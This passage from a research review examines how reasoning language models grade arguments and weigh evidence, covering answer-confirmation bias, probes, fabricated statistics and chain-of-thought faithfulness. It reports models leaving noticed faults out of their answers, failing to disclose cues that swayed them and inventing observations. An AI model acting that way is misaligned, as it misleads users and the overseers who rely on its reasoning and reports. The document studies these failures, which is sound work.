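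These labels are rough. On 100 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, Claude Haiku agreed with them 73% of the time on the first label and 75% on the second. The first label has only two options, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.45 when calculated from the counts. Claude Haiku labelled 47 of the traces as independent solving, but the researchers had classified 18 of those as following the student's steps. The study therefore probably overstates how often models solve the problem instead of checking the argument. GPT-6 Astra's defence of the toy-car solution was labelled as following the student's steps, so a model can read the argument and still excuse it.

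The second method used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activations. Probing requires access to a model's weights, so Sun and colleagues used four open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. They trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that the model had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. On new examples of the same kinds, the probe was right about 89% of the time for GPT-oss-20B. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe did worse than chance.

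That failure is limited evidence because the model's verdict was always correct in the training examples, so the probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of whether the reasoning was sound. Such a probe would necessarily fail on flawed solutions the model accepted. A second probe, trained on all three groups, avoids this problem. It also stayed near chance on those solutions for GPT-oss-20B, though results for the Qwen3 models varied.

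The results differ by type of flaw. GPT-oss-20B's verdicts caught 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, while a probe on its activations caught 84.0%. For missing premises, the figures were close, at 68.2% and 66.4%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models often detect shuffled steps internally, but the right answer overrides this in the verdict. The models may instead detect the disorder but not treat it as a serious fault. GPT-5.4 explicitly graded one shuffled solution this way, calling the order "not ideal" but finding no real logical flaw.

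The third method, activation patching, tests causation directly. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, for example from 9 to 10. They recorded the model's activations at the position of the wrong answer, then inserted them while the model graded the original text. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect.

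| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly influences the verdict. But patching in a wrong answer also adds a new mistake, and a model can reject the solution for that mistake without finding the original flaw. In an algebra solution full of invented axioms, the patch changed a coefficient from 21 to 22. GPT-oss-20B recalculated the expression and flagged the 22, but not the empty argument. Patching therefore shows that a model often approves a flawed solution because its answer is right, but not that the model would otherwise have found the flaw.

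Some of the failures that Sun and colleagues attribute to answer confirmation may instead be careless grading. Qwen3-4B continued to accept about half of the solutions even when both the argument and the answer were wrong. In one patched example, GPT-oss-20B approved an answer of 10 hours on the grounds that it was correct, though the right answer was 9. A model that had solved the problem and compared results would have rejected it.

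### Training on final answers

Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to training that rewards correct final answers. A model trained this way gets better at reaching answers, but the training doesn't directly reward checking whether each step follows from the last. They acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation, though other researchers have tested parts of it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small standard models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding them for correct final answers. They tested whether the reasoning mattered by cutting it short at successive points and checking whether the model already favoured its eventual answer. They also had another model work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the original question, to see whether the reasoning was sufficient by itself.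 In their main 3-billion-parameter model, training made the reasoning less important to the answer on 19 tasks and less sufficient on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Rewarding answers can therefore leave a model's own reasoning vague or irrelevant, but the models in this experiment didn't grade anyone else's reasoning.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether the explanation holds for critics. They had models compare two responses and list their reasons, then measured the share of human experts' reasons that appeared in the list. Training a judge only on whether it chose the right response lowered this share. Rewarding the reasons as well raised it from 25% to 37%, and the judge's verdicts also became more accurate.

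One of their examples resembles answer confirmation, but outside mathematics. A user asks for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. The reasoning model o3-mini correctly prefers the second response, but partly because its heading is "Under 100 Characters". The larger reasoning model o3 objects that the first response exceeds the limit, which is also one of the human experts' reasons. Overall, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. Both are reasoning models, so a reasoning phase alone doesn't determine whether a model checks a claim or takes it at face value.

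Developers train process reward models to score each step of a solution rather than only its answer, but Sun and colleagues found that they fail on VAIR too. The best model tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right ones. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps.

This is compatible with an explanation based on rewarding answers, because the step labels often depend on final answers too. Developers create such labels by having a model complete the solution from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a faulty step and still reach the right answer, so the faulty step gets a good label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that training on these labels produced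 a worse checker than training on human labels, even with three times as much data. A model trained on 860,000 automatically labelled solutions averaged 40.1 on a test of finding faulty steps, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples averaged 56.5.

Another, simpler explanation would cover both kinds of model. When a solution omits or shuffles steps, each remaining statement may still be true, so a grader that checks statements one at a time will find nothing false. To catch the flaw, it has to check whether each statement follows from the ones before it. Training on answers may contribute to the habit of checking statements separately, but there could be other causes.

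o1 marked down about a quarter of the VAIR solutions, while the newer Claude Fable 5 marked down more than four-fifths. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve how models evaluate reasoning. Those developers haven't published enough about their training to show what changed, but the improvement makes it unlikely that answer confirmation is unavoidable in reasoning models.

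### No standard model for comparison

Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models solve problems far better than they evaluate arguments. They tested no standard language model, so they can't show that reasoning made the models worse at evaluation. A standard model might have accepted even more of the flawed solutions. The team could have begun to test whether reasoning was responsible by running the smaller Qwen3 models on VAIR with thinking on and off. A standard model in the RealCritic study also approved correct answers with poor analyses, which is some reason to doubt that the weakness is limited to reasoning models.

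*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning and standard models on finding errors in maths solutions. Each model had to identify the first faulty step or say that there was none. The F1 score combines a model's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 71.5, compared with 49.3 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model of the same size and series. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o, a standard model.

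These gains can't come entirely from comparing answers. In the hardest part of the benchmark, 259 of the 759 faulty solutions had right final answers. A critic that looked only at answers could find at most 500 of the 759, or 65.9%. Even if it located the error in all of those and approved every sound solution, its score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.659 \times 1}{0.659 + 1} \approx 0.794$$

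o1-mini scored 0.824, so it must have found errors in at least some solutions with right answers. The errors in *ProcessBench* arose naturally, and many are false statements or miscalculations. Reasoning models may be good at finding those and still poor at noticing a missing or misplaced step.

In a test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), each model wrote a correct answer with deliberately flawed reasoning and then judged the result. Neither reasoning models nor standard models did consistently better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the intended flaw, the standard models GPT-4o and Mistral Large scored 1.00 and 0.47, while the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored −0.05 and 0.90. Because each model judged its own writing, GPT-5 may have scored lower than GPT-4o because it wrote subtler flaws or failed to write flawed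 reasoning at all.

### Outside mathematics

VAIR covers only mathematics, but a model reviewing a scientific paper may also accept a weak argument because it already rates the conclusion as true. Two studies of other tasks suggest that thinking can strengthen or weaken this kind of bias.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive visual puzzles. In 58 failed attempts, the model's reasoning reached the correct solution. In 36 of these, the model then returned to its original, wrong belief, and in 86% of those 36 it made up an observation. Models also invented evidence more often when they reasoned for longer, although harder puzzles may cause both.

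*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when they receive new information. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was much more accurate on updates that agreed with its earlier answer than on those that contradicted it. On rules that allow exceptions, the gap was about 67 percentage points, and the thinking variant almost eliminated it. The model had the information it needed in the text, whereas in *TuringSpace* it had to get it from an image, and rereading a text may correct a mistaken belief more easily than thinking longer about a misread image.

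## Whether the evidence is checked, reported and used

When a model reviews a paper and quotes a confidence interval to support its verdict, a reader will probably assume that the model checked whether the interval was credible, reported any problem it found, and based its verdict partly on the interval. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others hold. Researchers have tested them separately, mostly on tasks other than reviewing.

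### Checking the numbers

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked models for a single estimate. In one thread, an investment team discusses what share of its customers a company keeps. An analyst who has studied 2,400 accounts puts it at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. No sample of that size could give such a narrow interval:

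$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.017$$

The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the analyst's is nearly 60 times too narrow. In other versions of the thread, the analyst gives a believable interval, describes the method without statistics, or just states the estimate. An index measures how far the model follows the analyst:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

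Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. In one trial the analyst gave 49%, again with an impossible interval, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning and then estimated 52–55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

Across six models, when the analyst was the only dissenter, adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much.

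Pradhan and Goley also ran the experiment on four hybrid models with thinking on and off. They report that the index for impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the index for valid ones in both modes. This seems inconsistent with their experiment on prompts, where the gap for Sonnet 4.5 was 0.08 with thinking on, though both gaps are small. Thinking mainly changed how persuasive a described method was. In Qwen3-32B, a method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.24 over a bare claim with thinking on and by 0.11 with it off, while thinking made little difference in the three Claude models.

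These averages combine three very different threads. In the advertising thread, the impossible figure is a p-value of 0.00003 from a test in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into equal halves, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.0003. In the disease prevalence thread, the impossible figure is a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too noisy to allow more than about 0.75. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the dissenting source's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, which would be 25% if all four had equal weight.

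| Thread | Found the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention thread, an analyst who cited the impossible interval had no more influence than one who cited no statistics. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed almost the same pattern, so these models discounted numbers whose flaw was easy to see. In the advertising thread, Opus rarely found the flaw even when asked to look for it, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge. The disease thread best supports Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that models can detect fabricated statistics but fail to use this ability when combining sources. The comparison of thinking on and off pools all three threads, so it could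 hide a benefit of thinking in the retention thread, where checking is easiest.

The instructions also differed. The claim-alone test told the model to act as a statistical reviewer and look for problems, while the threads asked only for an estimate. As reviewers, all six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. A critic's instructions are much more like the reviewer's, so false criticisms may be a bigger risk for it than overlooked numbers.

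The traces show that a model can question a piece of evidence and still endorse its source. In the retention thread, the five models with readable traces questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials. The three Claude models still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of the trials where they had questioned the interval. That can be reasonable, because an analyst with the best method may deserve the most weight despite a misreported interval. But in one disease trial, Opus wrote that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the source. A critique that did this would contain an accurate figure that the model had questioned.

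Pradhan and Goley then told the models to think carefully and evaluate the sources critically, which made little difference. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered Opus's index from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. A checklist of the kinds of flaw lowered GPT-5.4's index from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call the overall result blanket scepticism because trust in valid evidence also fell. But in these two models it fell much less than trust in impossible statistics, so the instructions did make them more selective. The consistency instruction, however, reduced Sonnet 4.5's trust in valid and impossible statistics about equally, and the checklist made Qwen3-32B give more weight to both.

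Activations in two open-weight models suggest the same weakness. Pradhan and Goley trained linear probes on these activations to tell valid from impossible statistics, then tested the probes on a different subject. With only the claim in the prompt, the probes scored 0.87 and 0.88 on average (0.5 is chance), but they scored 0.52 and 0.56 in the four-source threads. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, so the models could still have recognized the problem while reasoning.

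### From the trace to the answer

A model may find a problem and still leave it out of its answer. On the faulty requests in *RPCBench*, models did this in 6,625 (26.9%) of the roughly 24,600 responses whose reasoning traces showed that the model had found the fault. The rate ranged from 19.9% for GPT-5.5 to 30.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The type of fault made a much larger difference. Models left out 73.2% of the problems they had noticed when the request lacked necessary information, but only 12.5% when it relied on facts that the supplied data couldn't confirm. Some of the omissions may be reasonable. In one request, a user wants a weight bench that can support "my weight and the plates I'm using", without giving either weight. One of the two benches lists a limit of 600 pounds and the other lists none. A model could notice the missing weights, recommend the 600-pound bench without mentioning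 them, and still give useful advice, but the benchmark would count this as a failure. Leaving out a known flaw is harder to justify in a critique, because the purpose of a critique is to identify flaws.

*RPCBench* also sorts the traces from each of seven reasoning models into ten equal groups by length and compares the groups. Three LLM judges decided whether the trace and the answer identified the fault. Full success also required the answer to name the root cause and handle the request properly.

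| Trace length within each model | Median tokens | Fault noticed in trace | Fault raised in answer | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth | 930 | 69.5% | 56.0% | 46.6% |
| Second | 1,458 | 77.1% | 59.6% | 48.6% |
| Fourth | 1,908 | 81.2% | 61.3% | 47.1% |
| Seventh | 2,828 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 39.1% |
| Ninth | 3,847 | 80.1% | 56.1% | 30.3% |
| Longest tenth | 4,855 | 70.2% | 38.9% | 18.2% |

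As traces got longer, detection of faults rose up to the seventh group, but full success peaked in the second and then declined. The answers also became less faithful to the data. The share with invented facts or outside information rose from 2.2% in the second group to 9.9% in the longest, although people agreed with the judges' ratings of faithfulness in only 75.6% of the cases they checked.

Harder requests may lead to both long traces and poor answers. The researchers adjusted for the model, the type of fault, the dataset and the length of the input. After this adjustment, detection in the trace still rose with length, from 58% to 90%, while full success fell from 50% to 23%. The adjusted curve for full success peaks at only 184 tokens, far below the median of even the shortest group, although the researchers describe success as peaking at intermediate lengths. The adjustment can't remove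 differences in difficulty between requests of the same type. Each response had a limit of 6,000 tokens, so some of the longest traces may have left too little room for a good answer. This could explain part of the sharp drop in the last group.

No model ran with thinking off, so the curves don't show whether thinking helps overall. But they are a reason not to treat a long trace as a sign of a careful critique.

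### Admitting what influenced the answer

A trace can also leave out the real reason for an answer, though this seems to happen less often with reasoning models than with standard ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, researchers added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a model switched to the suggested answer, another model judged whether its chain of thought described the cue's effect rather than merely repeating the cue.

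DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The rates for reasoning models from the Qwen and Gemini series were 47% and 68%. Rates for other cues were lower.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option | 25% | 3% |
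| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 6% | 0% |
| The user asking "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% |

The last cue is the most relevant to reviewing, because an author who disputes a criticism is in effect asking the reviewer whether it is sure. If a model then withdraws the criticism, its output will rarely include the author's pressure as the reason.

Long traces mention more things, so they might describe a cue by accident. The researchers checked how often models claimed to have been influenced when they had not switched answers, and the reasoning models kept their advantage on most cues. But both the standard and reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the study doesn't show what turning thinking on would do. Training on examples seems to account for much of the difference. A standard Llama model with 70 billion parameters almost never described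 the professor's influence, but a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces did so 48% of the time. Telling standard models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not help significantly.

Despite their advantage over standard models, reasoning models still leave many influences undisclosed. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the study found that both models often failed to mention what had influenced them, with disclosure rates as low as 25%.

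Even when a model mentions the influence in its trace, it may not mention it in its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often open-weight reasoning models acknowledged a hint in each place. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% of traces and 72.5% of answers, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 93.0% of traces and no answers. The paper calls this finding exploratory, and the follow-up describes the gap as approximate because it was measured by matching keywords, which can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement. A better measure is unlikely to eliminate a gap as wide as GPT-OSS-120B's.

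### Using the evidence in the verdict

A critique can list good evidence on both sides and then reach a verdict that ignores one of them. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, looked for this in fact-checking, where a judge reads a claim and its evidence and chooses between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". The instructions strongly favoured "conflicting" for mixed evidence, with detailed conditions and three worked examples. Even so, four recent models chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the 150 claims the dataset labels conflicting.

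To find out whether the judges had missed the opposing evidence, Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where taking a side was correct, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet 5 only 11.6%. The other two judges failed Xu's test of whether the question measured recognition reliably, so their results can't be used.

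In another version, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its list in view. The table shows what changed. The third column covers the cases where the judge still took a side, and the last covers claims whose evidence does favor one side.

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting evidence, before → after listing | Own list contained opposing evidence | Wrongly answered "conflicting", before → after listing |
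|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 18 of 27 | 9.0% → 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 23 of 33 | 5.1% → 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 27 of 58 | 4.0% → 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 13 of 37 | 18.0% → 13.0% |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges, but GPT-5.6 Terra gained partly by answering "conflicting" more often overall. It avoided 17 unjustified verdicts on conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more of the other claims "conflicting". gpt-oss-120b improved most clearly, taking a side less often without misjudging more of the one-sided claims.

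In most of the remaining cases, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had written down evidence against their verdicts, typically two items. Xu calls this overriding the evidence, but some of it may be ordinary weighing. For example, the evidence on one claim, that face masks cause hypoxia, refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. Answering "refutes" breaks the task's rules but isn't absurd. People also disagree about such cases. Two reviewers labelled 20 of the claims and never picked the same one as having a conflict that a judge should preserve. Xu therefore treats the rates as measures of agreement with the dataset's labels. A human reviewer may also have good reason to reject a paper after listing its strengths, so opposing evidence in a critique is a problem only if the critique doesn't explain why it matters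 less.

Xu turned reasoning off or down as far as possible in all four judges, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether extended thinking would connect the evidence to the verdict better. The judges still wrote a short explanation before each verdict. In a separate run with gpt-oss-120b, the probability of the verdict it gave was never below 99.998%, even when it took a side on conflicting evidence. The explanation had already determined the verdict by the time the model gave it, so a high probability doesn't show that the evidence was one-sided.

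Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges respond to labels that they would ignore if they decided on the evidence. The judges compared two summaries of a document, usually two paraphrases with the same content. The researchers kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels attributing each summary to a language model or an older extraction program.

The judges first saw false labels and then the true ones. When they gave a verdict with a brief explanation, they changed it 76% to 85% of the time after the labels changed. Telling them to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding barely helped, with revisions in 76% to 82% of cases. The researchers then tried a stricter procedure:

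1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. The procedure locks the notes so that the judge can't edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary using only the notes, and the scores determine the ranking.

With this procedure, the judges revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. It also made them less affected by redundant text, which shifted their verdicts by at most 2 percentage points when added to one summary, compared with 4 to 11 points for judges who just gave a verdict and 9 to 14 for those who only had the criteria.

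Some of this resistance probably comes from ties, which give judges little reason to change their verdicts when the labels change. Without labels, judges using the locked notes rated 82% to 94% of pairs equal, while those giving a direct verdict almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but these results don't show how well the procedure works when one text is better.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed heavily even when the verdict didn't. The figures are doubtful. They measure the difference between two explanations as

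$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

where $\cos(x, y)$ is the similarity of the explanations on a scale from −1 to 1. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same pair of summaries. In the padding experiment, the same measure gives values between 0.08 and 0.28.

All five judges in the study were standard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It shows that the order of work can matter a good deal in small models, because quotations constrain the verdict when the judge has to commit to them first. It is unknown whether collecting evidence in the trace constrains a reasoning model's verdict in the same way, since the model can still change those notes.

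### What a quotation tells the reader

Finding a quotation in the source confirms that the passage exists, but not that the model checked the numbers in it or looked for evidence on the other side. This may not matter much to an author who wants to fix a paper, because a criticism that the passage supports is useful even if the model found the quotation after reaching its verdict. A supervisor who uses the critique to decide whether to trust the rest of the model's judgement also needs to know how the model reached its verdict, because the reliability of the parts without quotations depends on it.

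How much an objection tells the reader also depends on whether someone asked for it. One way to measure this is the likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{there is a fault})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{there is no fault})}$$

In one *RPCBench* test, models received 400 pairs of requests, one faulty and one sound in each pair, and were not told to look for faults. They objected to 49.45% of the faulty requests and 0.55% of the sound ones, a ratio of about 90. An unprompted objection was therefore strong evidence of a fault, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that a request was sound, because the models missed about half the faults. Pradhan and Goley's statistical reviewers objected to every claim, valid or not, so their ratio was 1 and an objection from them was not evidence of a fault. Most critiques come from requests like theirs, so readers have to check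 the content of each criticism, for example by recalculating a confidence interval.

Each assumption behind a quotation needs its own test:

- **Checking:** Give the critic two versions of a paper that differ in one number, possible in one and impossible in the other. A critic that checks should object to the impossible number and leave the possible one alone.
- **Reporting:** Compare the problems in the trace with those in the final critique. This works only where the developer provides the full trace, and someone has to decide which omissions were reasonable.
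- **Use:** Remove or reverse the quoted passage in the paper, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, other evidence may have been enough, so the test may have to remove several passages together.

Pradhan and Goley have run something close to the first test with thinking on and off, but on estimates rather than critiques.

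## Separating test-time reasoning from scale, training data and length

Reasoning models can differ from standard ones in size, training data and critique length, as well as in whether they reason before answering. Comparisons vary in how many of the first three differences they control for.

### What each comparison holds fixed

The table ranks four designs from weakest to strongest as tests of whether thinking causes a difference. Each design also holds fixed everything that the designs above it hold fixed.

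| Design | Holds fixed | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different makers | Papers and prompt | Size, training data, post-training, length |
| Matched pair | Base model or series, and usually size | Post-training, length |
| One hybrid model, thinking on and off | All the weights | Length, reasoning that continues with thinking off, uneven training of the two modes |
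| The same hybrid model with equal token budgets | Number of tokens | How the model spends the tokens |

In Żurawicki and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 pointed to more places in the paper under review than DeepSeek-V3 did. This is the weakest kind of evidence about the effect of test-time reasoning, because almost everything about the two models differs.

Matched pairs, such as Huang's four, remove some of these differences but not differences in post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. R1's extra post-training could lead it to cite better evidence than V3 even if its reasoning trace contributed nothing.

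The reasoning and non-reasoning modes of a hybrid model both have access to everything the model has learned. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared the two modes on verdicts, and Pradhan and Goley compared them on false statistics.

Equal token budgets help test whether thinking improves critiques only because the model gets to write more. Suppose a hybrid model with thinking on writes a 4,500-token trace and a 500-token review. With thinking off, it could use the same 5,000 tokens to write ten reviews and keep the criticisms that recur in most of them. Repetition like this can help a standard model. In *Multi-Crit*, taking a majority vote over repeated judgements helped o4-mini get every criterion right in 37.1% of open-ended cases, up from 32.8%. GPT-4o, a standard model, made similar gains, though other models didn't improve consistently.

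This design also has a limit, because a model that uses its extra tokens to draft and revise is reasoning in its visible output. In that case, the comparison shows whether reasoning works better in a separate trace, but not whether reasoning helps.

### Dividing up a 25-point gap

Even perfect measurements may not give a single figure for what test-time reasoning contributes. In this invented example, researchers measure the share of criticisms that sound evidence supports:

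| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 40% | 45% (prompted to reason) |
| Reasoning-trained model | 55% (thinking off) | 65% (thinking on) |

The gap between the standard model in normal use and the reasoning model with thinking on is 25 points. If we add reasoning first, it accounts for 5 points (40% to 45%) and training for 20 (45% to 65%). If we add training first, it accounts for 15 points (40% to 55%) and reasoning for 10 (55% to 65%).

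The two answers differ because reasoning helps the trained model more than the untrained one. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is

$$(65 - 55) - (45 - 40) = 5 \text{ points}$$

If the two effects were additive, the reasoning model with thinking on would score 40 + 5 + 15 = 60%. The remaining 5 points appear only when a model has both the training and the chance to reason, so neither accounts for them alone. For instance, training may have taught the model to return to the paper and check a suspicion, which helps only when it has room to do so. Averaging over the two orders in which the effects can be added gives 7.5 points to reasoning and 17.5 to training, but splitting the interaction equally is only a convention.

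The 10-point figure applies to someone who already uses the hybrid model and is deciding whether thinking is worth paying for. Someone with only the standard model can expect 5 points from a better prompt.

The prompted figure could also be lower than the unprompted one. In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) asked ten standard models whether answers to reasoning problems were correct. Asking for an analysis before the verdict lowered the models' average score from 48.2 to 41.0. GPT-3.5 fell from 69.9 to 51.4, while GPT-4 lost only about three points. Part of the reason is that some models called fewer answers wrong after writing an analysis. About half the answers were wrong, but Vicuna-13B ruled against 22% of all the answers without an analysis and under 5% with one. If prompting lowered the 40% in the invented example to 35%, reasoning would account for either −5 or +10 points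 of the same gap.

### Reasoning with thinking switched off

*Thinking Inertia* found that models often keep reasoning when the user turns thinking off, contrary to what the hybrid design assumes. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens on problems from the AIME 2024 competition with thinking on and 4,062 with it off, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older standard model. In one answer, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty but interrupted its visible solution to write that something was not correct.

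It is less clear how closely the reasoning that remains with thinking off resembles normal thinking. An LLM judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that Qwen3 models wrote in this mode. But the example prompt that Wang and colleagues print tells the model to reason step by step, so some visible working is to be expected. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 184 times in Qwen3-8B's AIME answers with thinking off, compared with 12,184 times with it on. The remaining reasoning therefore seems to be mostly ordinary working, with little of the second-guessing typical of a thinking trace.

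If the leftover reasoning helps, it raises the score with thinking off and makes the effect of thinking look too small. Let $T$ be the true benefit of test-time reasoning and $\lambda$ the share of it that the model keeps with thinking off:

$$\text{measured effect} = (1 - \lambda)\,T$$

Leakage makes the effect of test-time reasoning look smaller than it is and the effect of training look larger. If a third of the benefit of reasoning leaked in the invented example, the measured 10 points would correspond to a true effect of 15. The reasoning-trained model would score 50% rather than 55% if it really stopped reasoning, so training would account for 10 points instead of 15.

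Wang and colleagues' own training experiment suggests that this bias could be large. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model in three ways, each with 80,000 examples: only reasoning traces, only direct answers, or a mixture of both (the hybrid). On 500 maths problems, the hybrid scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, so comparing the two modes suggests that thinking adds about 9 points. The model trained only on direct answers scored 53.1%, 33 points below the hybrid with thinking on. With thinking off, the hybrid wrote 2,971 tokens per answer and the direct-answer model wrote 430, so leakage probably explains a good part of the 24-point gap between them. But the hybrid's training on reasoning traces may also have raised its score, and the experiment can't separate that effect from leakage.

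On the same maths problems, a training recipe that reduced the leakage cut a hybrid model's average answer with thinking off from 1,086 to 586 tokens without lowering accuracy. On science and engineering questions, it cut the average from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the recipe as maintaining accuracy, but it did so only in maths. The leaked reasoning had apparently improved accuracy little in maths but a great deal in science and engineering.

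Hybrid comparisons can also overstate the benefit of thinking. If a developer put little effort into the non-thinking mode, that mode may do worse than a good standard model. The same overstatement can happen when researchers remove the reasoning from a model that has only learned to answer after reasoning, as Şahinuç and colleagues did.

In matched pairs, too, the model without a thinking mode can still reason at length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, tested one such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It wrote 9,932 tokens per answer on the AIME maths problems and solved 63.3% of them, but wrote only 445 tokens per answer on a set of difficult science questions. Comparisons between the Instruct and Thinking versions of a Qwen3 model, including two of Huang's, may therefore compare two reasoning models on hard maths, but come closer to comparing a reasoning model with a standard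 one on other tasks.

*Path-Lock Expert* also proposes a cleaner switch between modes. Each layer of the model has two copies of its feed-forward block, one for each mode, and the user's choice of mode determines which copy is used for the whole response. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B's AIME answers were 4,101 tokens long, compared with 8,665 under ordinary hybrid training. Reflective words were about 17 times rarer, and accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. However, the method loses the main advantage of hybrid models for research on causes, because the two modes no longer share all their weights and a difference between them could again come from training.

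Both papers tested maths and other questions with definite answers. Leakage would be harder to spot in a critique, which has to give reasons anyway. A researcher could ask the model to list its criticisms before explaining them, which would leave it less room to reason in the visible text before committing to an objection.

### Scale

In 2023, whether a model was a useful critic depended mainly on its size. Luo and colleagues tested several model families, including PaLM 2 and LLaMA, in a range of sizes. On maths problems and questions about common misconceptions, every model of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing, and only the largest PaLM 2 was clearly better. On code, even that model was right only 54% of the time. All the models wrote an analysis before giving a verdict, so reasoning first was not enough to make a small model a useful critic.

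Larger models weren't always better at judging answers either. PaLM 2 models of every size stayed close to chance when judging their own answers to the misconception questions. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, but a model that believes a misconception will also accept it when checking. More test-time reasoning might fail to help for the same reason.

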